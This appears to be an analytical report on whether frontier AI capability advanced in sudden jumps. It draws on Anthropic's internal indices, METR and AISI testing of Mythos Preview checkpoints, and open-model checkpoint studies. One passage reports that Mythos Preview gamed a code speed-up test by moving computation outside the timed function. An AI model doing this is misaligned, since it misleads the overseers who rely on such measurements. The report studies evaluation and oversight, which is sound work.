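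Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from interviews in which the people behind the gains said they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the reason it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers some more information, but other readers can't learn what the advances were, how many there were, or whether the researchers underestimated the help they had.

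If the account is right, Anthropic can trace the bend to specific advances, which is evidence that progress sometimes comes in large steps. Anthropic does not draw this conclusion. A company that improves through hundreds of small changes would find it hard to name the ones responsible for a bend.

Anthropic also points out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it. Any AI contribution to that work came from earlier, weaker models, and Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it does not show how much Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 contributed.

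The argument with the most disputed numbers concerns productivity. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic replies that research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of 2, and that a factor of 2 would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. The relation can be written as

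speed-up in progress = (speed-up in staff output)^ε

where ε measures how far extra work turns into extra progress. If it takes a 40-fold uplift to double the pace, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. Greenblatt, the researcher who wrote about ImageNet, estimates instead that a fourfold uplift yields a factor of about 1.75. That makes ε about 0.40, and an uplift of between five and six would then be enough to double the pace.

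The disagreement is about how tightly computing power limits research, and none of the published series measures that. The fourfold figure is also uncertain. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal opt-in poll with 130 responses and warned that quick answers to such a question are unreliable.

Early claims that Mythos Preview had made breakthroughs also looked weaker when Anthropic followed them up. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it was unclear who deserved credit once the company had reconstructed the timeline. Anthropic notes that the follow-up was biased because it covered only positive claims, so it could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

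From June, the company added its internal measures of AI-assisted research, which it publishes only in part, for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to take them on trust. It reports that they remain short of a doubling and showed no discontinuity when Opus 5 arrived. It would have expected staff to adopt Opus 5 faster if the model had been a larger practical advance than its score suggests. Staff adoption is a useful check on a benchmark score because employees have little reason to switch to a model that is better only on benchmarks.

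### Which benchmarks count

Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is which benchmarks to include. A different reasonable set could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. The company used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is also a selection.

Most of those benchmarks were too easy for the model. Scores near a test's maximum give only a rough estimate of capability, so the index score depends mostly on the few tests at the model's level. The reported error bars cover part of this problem. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that held 95% of the results. That range shows how much the score depends on which existing tests are included, but harder tests that nobody had yet written could move the score outside it.

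Anthropic checked the slope ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend on its release day. In the method section, Anthropic reports that the checks confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but in the conclusion it writes that the degree of the bend varies significantly across the changes it made. Both can be true if the direction of the bend was stable but its size was not. A line with only eight points could not support a stronger claim.

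Critics suspect that Anthropic trains harder for the skills its own tests measure, which would raise its internal scores faster than scores on outside tests. The writer Ramez Naam put Mythos Preview on the public ECI scale and got a less impressive result, but his conversion is weak evidence. He reports that a Claude model did it, and its value for Claude 3 Opus does not match the public score, though most of its other values do.

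The public index offers a better check, because Epoch AI has scored the later models with its own tests. Fable 5 is 4.8 points above Opus 4.8 on that index and 5.8 points above it on the AECI. Internal benchmarks may exaggerate the step a little, but it also appears in outside testing. Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major step forward in writing exploits.

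The step looks smaller next to other companies' models. Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point on the public index. The AECI chart of Claude models can't show whether Anthropic jumped ahead of the field in April or caught up with it.

### Models, not checkpoints

A lab's own capability series could have a point for every week of training, but the AECI has one for each finished model. Anthropic takes snapshots of its models throughout training, and the results in the Mythos Preview card come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted.

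Anthropic evidently has more scores than it publishes. In June it compared Mythos 5 with the highest score of any Mythos Preview snapshot, so it must have scored several. Those scores, with their dates, would show whether Mythos Preview's ability rose steadily from February to April or in one short burst, which the highest score alone cannot show. The highest score also tends to be a lucky one, and Anthropic used it as the baseline for Mythos 5's gain.

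The research test results for Opus 5, including its AECI score, come from an earlier snapshot that Anthropic judged representative of the final model. The chart plots the score at the release date, so the measured ability existed some time earlier, though Anthropic does not state how much earlier.

The series therefore has most of the limits of the public record. It improves on that record by including Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public could use a comparable model. But it dates models by announcement, omits those that did not set a record, and has gaps of two months or more in which a steep rise cannot be distinguished from an overnight jump.

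### A series with a stopwatch

For another internal series, which doesn't depend on a statistical index, Anthropic gives each model the code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code faster. The score is the old training time divided by the new one, so a score of 4 means training takes a quarter of the time. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4.

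Scores come from timing the code, so no one has to judge the answers. The models still found ways to cheat. Mythos Preview, for example, moved the computation outside the only function being timed. Anthropic excluded such trials, and people checked every trial with a top score.

In June 2026 Anthropic discovered that its timings had been unreliable. The test had run on virtual machines with different processors, and the speed-up depended on which one a run got. The company repeated the test using the same processor for every run, averaging roughly 30 trials per model.

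| Model | Speed-up as first listed | Speed-up on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 35.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4 | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 32.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 69.6 |

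In the first set of figures, the speed-up doubled about every 78 days between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was about three weeks behind that trend. After the correction to fixed hardware, the doubling time is 87 days and Mythos Preview is three and a half weeks ahead. Both gaps are much smaller than the five months on the AECI. The original speed-up figure for Mythos Preview is also in doubt, since Anthropic reported 51.9 in the model's own card but listed 42.4 as the published value two months later.

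The largest step in the corrected series came earlier, between Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Opus 4.5 eight weeks later, when the speed-up rose by a factor of 2.5. Anthropic's models thus had their biggest jump in November 2025 on the training-code test and in April 2026 on the AECI. A jump in general ability should show in both internal measures. They differ partly because the AECI averages over many skills, while the training-code test covers one.

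With ten models in a little over a year, this series is denser than the AECI, partly because it keeps models that did not set a record, so it can also show declines. Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7 because, according to Anthropic's transcripts, it usually stopped after one more round of improvement and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. The average speed-up depends on persistence as well as skill, so a change in a model's working habits can look like a jump or a drop in capability.

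Scores on the test are also nearing its upper limit. Opus 5 scored 68.5, slightly less than Mythos 5. Anthropic then made a harder version that starts from already optimised code, on which Opus 5 scored 14.2 and Mythos 5 scored 8.4. An apparent plateau on the easier version is therefore weak evidence of a plateau in ability.

OpenAI's chart of how well its base models predict text avoids several of these difficulties. Prediction error is a calculated quantity, it has no obvious maximum as benchmark scores do, and the chart includes a model that the public can't use. But the chart can have only one point for each pretraining run, and several products often share a run, so it is even sparser than a chart of releases. It also omits changes made after pretraining. If OpenAI built its first reasoning models on an existing base model, the step of September 2024, the largest in the public record,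 would not appear on it.

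## Outside tests of unreleased models and early checkpoints

Outside testers examined an earlier snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic used for most of its published scores. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, measured two versions of the model. Its results show part of the improvement that a chart of finished models leaves out.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

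AISI's hardest tests are simulated attacks on small computer networks with no active defenders. One has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint finished the whole exercise in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, which AISI received later, finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

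Ten attempts per checkpoint leave plenty of room for luck. If two equally able checkpoints had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. On the second network, an equally able newer checkpoint would get all three successes about 11% of the time. Both results favor the newer checkpoint, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

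Epoch AI used a broader measure, its index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, to compare each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5.

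The trend would have reached GPT-5.5's score in July and the April version's score in early November, so the gain between the early and April versions was roughly three to four months of ordinary progress. If the outsiders' checkpoint was no older than the version Anthropic gave its staff on 24 February, that gain took at most six weeks.

That is more than twice the trend's pace, but it may be normal. A new model starts with no ability and overtakes its predecessor during training, so its score must rise faster than the frontier for a while. Judging whether this rise was unusual would require scores from earlier models' training, which their developers have not published.

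If the early version was the one that staff received on 24 February, it was already about five months ahead of the trend that day. This somewhat overstates its lead, because the trend line is based on release dates. Still, on these assumptions, most of the lead existed six weeks before the announcement, and the last weeks of training added the rest.

### One name for two models

Epoch AI compiled this evidence in June 2026 because people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a leap, as Anthropic had claimed. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Some of the scores they relied on came from the early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, so both sides could be right about the version they had in mind. On AISI's simulated network, the early checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each completed 3 runs in 10, while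 the newer checkpoint completed 6.

The choice of benchmarks made the confusion worse. On many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models, scores were already close to the maximum, which is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the problems on one benchmark were described too vaguely to solve as intended, so it treated 95% as a perfect score, and it suspects that the true maximum is even lower. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the April version became clear only when harder benchmarks came out. In April, an analyst with the right checkpoint and every available score could still have underestimated the gap.

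Epoch AI's seven-month estimate applies mainly to one skill, writing code that exploits a known flaw. No public benchmark was hard enough to test how well the model finds flaws, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, a spike that coincided with the limited release. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI leaves open how much better the model is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Release changes how many people use a model and how much they spend on it, so counts of real-world results can jump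 on a release date without a jump in ability.

The two versions also complicate comparisons between measures. METR measured its time horizon for "Mythos Preview" on an early version, while Anthropic scored the final snapshot on its own index. If the two measures give different sizes for the step, part of the gap may come from differences between the versions.

### Why a test at its ceiling cannot size a jump

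METR tested the early version in March 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. AISI calculates that METR's horizons at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.2 months. If the 50% horizon had grown at the same pace from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, it would have reached about 10 hours by April. METR's interval includes that value, so the model could have been on trend. The upper end of the interval is about ten months ahead of the trend.

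The estimate is this vague because the model succeeded at nearly every task. If its success rate has hardly fallen on the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any in the test, and many different curves fit the results.

A simplified curve shows how little information is left. Let H be the 50% horizon and ℓ the length of a task, with

chance of success = 1 / (1 + ℓ/H)

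Suppose the test has six tasks of ten hours each, and a model tries each one once.

| True horizon | Chance of success on one task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 83% | 33% |
| 200 hours | 95% | 75% |
| 800 hours | 99% | 93% |

A perfect result is less than three times as likely for a model with a horizon of 800 hours as for one with a horizon of 50, although the two are four doublings apart, or almost a year and a half of progress at the rate above. More attempts at the same six tasks would help less than they would if the attempts were independent, because a model that can do a task once can usually do it again.

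AISI ran into this problem with its own cyber tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI could calculate a horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), compared with up to 100 million on the simulated networks. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but AISI finds that recent models gain the most from a larger allowance. The limit therefore makes a jump look smaller than it is.

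Even with the limit, both models were well above AISI's trend, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. AISI's estimate of how fast cyber horizons double had also just changed, from every 8 months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February 2026. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A model that suddenly doubled the best horizon would have been eight months ahead of trend by the November estimate, but less than five months ahead by the February one.

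Longer tasks would allow more precise estimates, and METR has since added some, but the November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models. If METR measured an unreleased checkpoint at the upper limit of the old tasks, that estimate will stay imprecise unless METR gets access to the checkpoint again.

### The best internal models of four companies

If outsiders test a model only shortly before its release, the developer's release schedule still determines when they test it. METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models at the time, whether or not they planned to release them. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview during that period, so METR's time horizon for the early version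 probably came from this assessment.

The companies also shared private information about what their models could do, how staff used them, and how fast progress was. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically checking a whole company is a much more promising way to assess the risks of misaligned AI than checking one model at its public release. Periodic checks are also better for measuring progress, because if METR gave every company the same tests at fixed dates, neither the release lag nor the choice of which models to release would affect the results.

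A single round of testing, though, shows only how capable models are at one time, not how fast they are improving. METR found that the internal models could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when success was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement. The executive summary gives no rate of progress. METR expected capabilities to keep advancing rapidly in the months that followed, but readers did not get the companies' trend data.

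The terms of publication explain part of this. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier agreements, but they could redact or anonymise their non-public information. Any company could also leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth left, or whether one of the four would have left if its results had been less flattering. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor central to its assessment. These choices make sense for a tester that depends on goodwill, but they remove the company-by-company scores needed to detect jumps.

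METR "tentatively" planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two exercises, one from February to March 2026 and one from August to October 2026. The dates of the second match those of METR's investigation that covered only Anthropic. No second report on all four companies has appeared, so the industry-wide series still has one data point.

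### What the Anthropic investigation added

The second exercise examined one company in more depth. METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and documents on AI-led research, and it interviewed about 15 people. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the data covered three internal models better than any the public has seen, and that scores rose faster from around October 2025.

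The unreleased models help distinguish a single step in April from a lasting change of pace. Suppose again that Anthropic's index rose by 5.8 points at once in April and otherwise kept to its old rate. A line that starts from the old trend in mid-October 2025 and is fitted to the record-setting public models up to September would be 1.56 times as steep as the old trend. Adding the three unreleased models at the dates when their training ended, still assuming a single step, would lower the ratio to 1.52, because later models dilute the step's effect. But thezvi notes that when METR added the newer internal models, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

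This counts against a single step but doesn't rule it out, since METR's 95% interval starts at 1.5. A second step in the summer would also fit the evidence. The three models' scores, with dates, would help decide between these explanations, and METR has seen them.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He added that the investigation was separate from the work of the permanent outside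 evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit.

With more access, METR still had to rely on judgement. It notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Its best guess is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

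METR and Anthropic also interpreted the same private data differently. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

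### Short access on the developer's terms

Ordinary tests before release are much shorter. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the access times that developers and testers have disclosed. For some models, the list gives the day an outside tester first had access. Miclchen drafted it with Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only parts of it, so it is a starting point for finding the original documents.

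| Model | First dated outside access | Public release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 |

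These dates show that a version of each model existed one to four weeks before its release. At 14 ECI points a year, that is between 0.3 and 1.1 points of progress, less than the error on a single score. The true release lags may be much longer, because developers bring in outside testers late. Early access to Mythos Preview was more useful partly because Anthropic then kept the model from the public for months.

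Short access also limits what testers can measure. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, received two checkpoints of the model but gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments would take too long to develop. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. METR (2026) had half that time with Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final version.

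The public usually sees the results of outside tests when the model is released or later. METR lists its reports on o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5 under the days OpenAI released those models. Its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in October 2024, four months after the model's release. A developer or a government may therefore learn of a jump before the public does.

The developer also chooses which snapshot outsiders test. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. If such a score goes on a chart under the finished model's name, the model looks weaker than it is and a real step looks smaller. A later test of the finished model then looks like a sudden gain. The error can be large, since the two versions of Mythos Preview were three to four months of cyber progress apart.

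Some outside testers have had access to several snapshots of the same model. Between early March and late June 2024, OpenAI's external testers could use versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training, and Microsoft's testers examined several checkpoints of GPT-5 over several weeks. They were looking for ways to misuse the models or break their safeguards. Running the same capability tests on every snapshot would have produced a dated series of scores for each model.

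## Open models measured at every stage of training

A few developers publish the checkpoints saved during a training run as well as the finished model. Anyone can download them, run the same test on each and plot the scores against the amount of training. Because the model design and the test stay fixed, release dates and rivals' launches can't create a jump in the scores. If the score jumps between two checkpoints, a researcher can often test the ones in between to see whether the jump was several smaller gains. These models are the closest the field has to a controlled experiment on jumps. Outsiders have had only scattered snapshots of frontier models.

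*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) is the standard collection, though it is old for the field. It has 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). All were trained on the same text in the same order, except that half used a version with duplicates removed. Each model has 154 checkpoints, 144 evenly spaced and ten from the first 512 training steps. GPT-Neo, the next best-documented family at the time, had 30.

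Newer open models train for much longer, and the gaps between their checkpoints vary widely. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the spacing for two fully open models, Apertus and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web search, covers 54 checkpoints.

| Model | Length of pretraining, in tokens | Gap between checkpoints | Gap as a share of the run |
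|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 300 billion | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B | About 6 trillion | About 4 billion | Under 0.1% |
| Apertus 8B | 15 trillion | About 210 billion | 1.4% |
| ZGCM-1 | 4.2 trillion | About 78 billion | 1.9% |

### Sudden abilities and coarse tests

Researchers first argued about jumps of this kind when they compared models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

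Their argument rests on a short calculation. Suppose a task takes L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the answer. If the steps are independent,

chance of solving the task = p^L

Let accuracy per step rise smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95 over four models, and give them tasks of 20 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task | Expected correct answers out of 50 | Chance of none correct |
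|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 0.6 | 56% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 17.9 | Practically zero |

Each model is 5 points better than the previous one at a single step, but on the whole task the first improvement adds less than 3 points and the last adds almost 24. A small test exaggerates this contrast. On a 50-question test, a model with a success rate below 2% gets fewer than one question right on average, and the weakest model will more often than not score zero and seem to lack the ability altogether.

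The two measures used for frontier models partly guard against this. The ECI fits a separate slope to each benchmark, so a test made of long tasks can have a steep slope without causing a jump in the index. The improvement also looks less dramatic when measured as a time horizon. If all steps take equally long, the 50% horizon grows from 3.1 steps to 13.5, a little over two doublings.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When the whole answer had to be right, accuracy seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model. When they counted wrong characters instead, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size, and with more test questions even the small models beat chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks,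 appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit.

The reply explains many jumps, but it has two limits. The GPT-3 comparison included only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so a smooth curve through the four points can't rule out a jump between those two sizes. And all-or-nothing accuracy is what matters to anyone who needs the sum done correctly, even if the underlying progress is gradual.

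Checkpoints saved during training helped fill the gaps between released models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored such checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, using accuracy and two metrics that give partial credit. On all three metrics, performance rose sharply only once a model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level. By then it was fairly clear that changing the metric would not remove every jump.

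### Abilities that turn out to be gradual

Scores on broad benchmarks mostly rise without sudden jumps. *ZGCM-1* ran the same tests on all 54 checkpoints, without training them further first. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the average over five neighbouring checkpoints was 13.7% at the start, 28.3% near one trillion tokens, 36.5% near 2.5 trillion and 43.5% at the end. The paper warns that its three smallest tests have only 50 questions each, so one answer moves the score by 2 points and only the overall trend is meaningful. Averaging five checkpoints reduces this noise, but it would also blur any jump that took less than about 300 billion tokens.

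*How2Everything* (2026), which tests how well models write instructions for practical tasks, reports a similar curve for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The model scored 0.1, 2.6, 4.7, 7.1, 7.7, 8.4, 8.8 and 10.4 at eight successive pretraining checkpoints. The 1-billion-parameter version rose slowly to 1.6 over its own eight checkpoints, then reached 6.4 after midtraining, a short extra phase of training on selected data. The change in training data is the obvious cause of this fourfold gain.

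*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) covers 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The study used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a feature from the network's internal state. In this one model, some features became readable in a jump, while syntax and the meaning of word combinations became readable gradually.

### Abilities that stay abrupt

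Narrow skills behave differently. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The four tasks included repeating a string, completing a pattern, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The researchers looked for the first of each run's 154 checkpoints that gave the right answer.

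They then tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, a smooth measure that would meet the 2023 reply's standard. It stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied between runs, and it came earlier on average in larger models and never came in some small ones. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. They tested each task with a single prompt, which makes the jump look sharper than an average over many prompts would, because the jump comes at slightly different times for different prompts.

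Even when checkpoints are closely spaced, a gradual improvement between two of them can look like a jump. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measured how well five Pythia models copy a repeated random sequence. The advantage from copying was 0.02 nats (a unit of prediction error) at 1.07 billion tokens and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint. Those checkpoints are steps 512 and 1,000 in Pythia's schedule, so the amount of training nearly doubled between them, and they locate the jump much less precisely than neighbouring checkpoints late in the run would. All five models improved sharply in that same gap, which may mean that they learn to copy at the same point in training or only that the gap is too wide to show differences in timing.

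The same study found a warning sign one checkpoint earlier, when copying was still negligible. An internal component that copying depends on, which attends to the previous token, had already reached about ten times its baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work, notes more generally that a model's behaviour can change suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. It also warns that, if a little extra training can bring out a new ability, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

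A model's accuracy on a task can fall and recover during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. Their prompts contain a simple pattern that the model could follow instead of working out the answer. One type shows 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

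The swing is too large to be sampling error on 494 questions. It also appeared when answers were scored by probability instead of as right or wrong, and averaging the parameters of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. An observer's conclusion therefore depends on which checkpoints are available. Someone with only the two outer checkpoints could conclude that nothing happened, while someone with only the last two could conclude that the model suddenly gained an ability within 20 billion tokens.

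But the prompts test whether the model follows the pattern or does the sum, not whether it can do arithmetic. Performance on ten ordinary datasets, including maths word problems, stayed stable throughout, so an index built from ordinary benchmarks would probably have missed these changes in behaviour. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general ways of solving a problem compete for capacity in the network, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they steadied the behaviour in either direction by choosing the training data.

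### How sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

Gradual totals and abrupt parts are compatible, and two studies trace the connection. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, ran more than 110 pretraining runs with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. They followed the loss, or prediction error, on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. For a typical token it stays on a plateau, drops within a short stretch of training, and settles on a lower plateau. They describe this with

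loss(a) ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

where a is the amount of training, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, Δ is the size of the drop, λ its steepness, and τ the moment at which the model learns the token. The drops have similar shapes, and what differs is τ. Many tokens have an early τ and progressively fewer a late one, and the sum of all the drops reproduces the familiar smooth loss curve.

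These training runs show the same effect that this report described earlier for small random advances. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found that even the loss curve for a single example can hide several steps. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their loss curves separated the digit positions, but the skill of carrying a digit showed up only after they split each curve into contributions from different directions of change in the network.

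This smoothing only works if the steps fall at different times. If many skills depend on one new training method, they may all improve together, and a broad average would jump too. The ECI's rise in September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, could be an example, though we can't confirm this from public scores.

Sudden steps can also be fairly predictable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They ran 91 simple tasks on about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training, and recorded when the model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Models learned copying first, then simple string operations, and multi-step arithmetic near the end. The order was much the same in every model, with an average rank correlation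 of 0.81 between pairs, although the paper reports 45 pairs and nine models make only 36. The agreement disappeared when the researchers defined success relative to each model's own best score. Predicting the order is also less informative than predicting the timing, which in the Pythia runs depended on the random starting point.

This randomness matters when comparing finished models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks models of the same size succeed or fail depending on the random seed, so one set of seeds gives a smooth trend across sizes and another gives a leap. This held for continuous metrics too. Companies are unlikely to repeat a frontier training run several times with different seeds to check how much the result depended on chance.

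### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own kind of jump. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes runs with Qwen3-4B on two types of programming problem and with Nemotron-14B on a third. In each run, the share of training problems on which the model's program passed every test stayed low for a long time, rose sharply, then levelled off. In one run, performance collapsed when training continued.

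Passing every test is an all-or-nothing metric, so the 20-step calculation seems to apply, but here the model also learns from the result. At 80% accuracy per step, only one in 87 attempts at a 20-step task earns a reward, compared with more than one in three at 95%. While rewards are rare, many come from lucky guesses that teach nothing, and once the model starts to earn them reliably, it masters the task quickly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model of training. A partial-credit score might show slow progress during the plateau, but the surge would remain because it reflects faster learning.

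These are narrow families of problems. Companies train on many tasks of different lengths, so the surges should overlap and partly average out, as the token losses do.

### What carries over to frontier models

The arithmetic of metrics and test sizes applies to any model, as does the finding that a smooth average can include skills that appear abruptly. A straight line on the ECI is therefore no evidence that a particular dangerous skill will emerge slowly. The sizes and dates of the jumps are harder to generalize to other models.

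Training time is a different axis from calendar time. If a run of five trillion tokens takes three months, the 20 billion tokens in which OLMo3 lost or regained its score take about nine hours. Most jumps within a run also don't advance the frontier, because the model is only learning to do what earlier models already could. This report counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it goes beyond the best existing model. None of the open checkpoint series in these studies contains one, because the models were behind the frontier.

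The open models are also small. Many of the abrupt changes appeared in networks with fewer than half a billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these studies has 70 billion. Wen and colleagues found that larger models resisted shortcuts more often but still flipped on harder tasks, so a frontier model may well flip on tasks that no one has yet thought to test.

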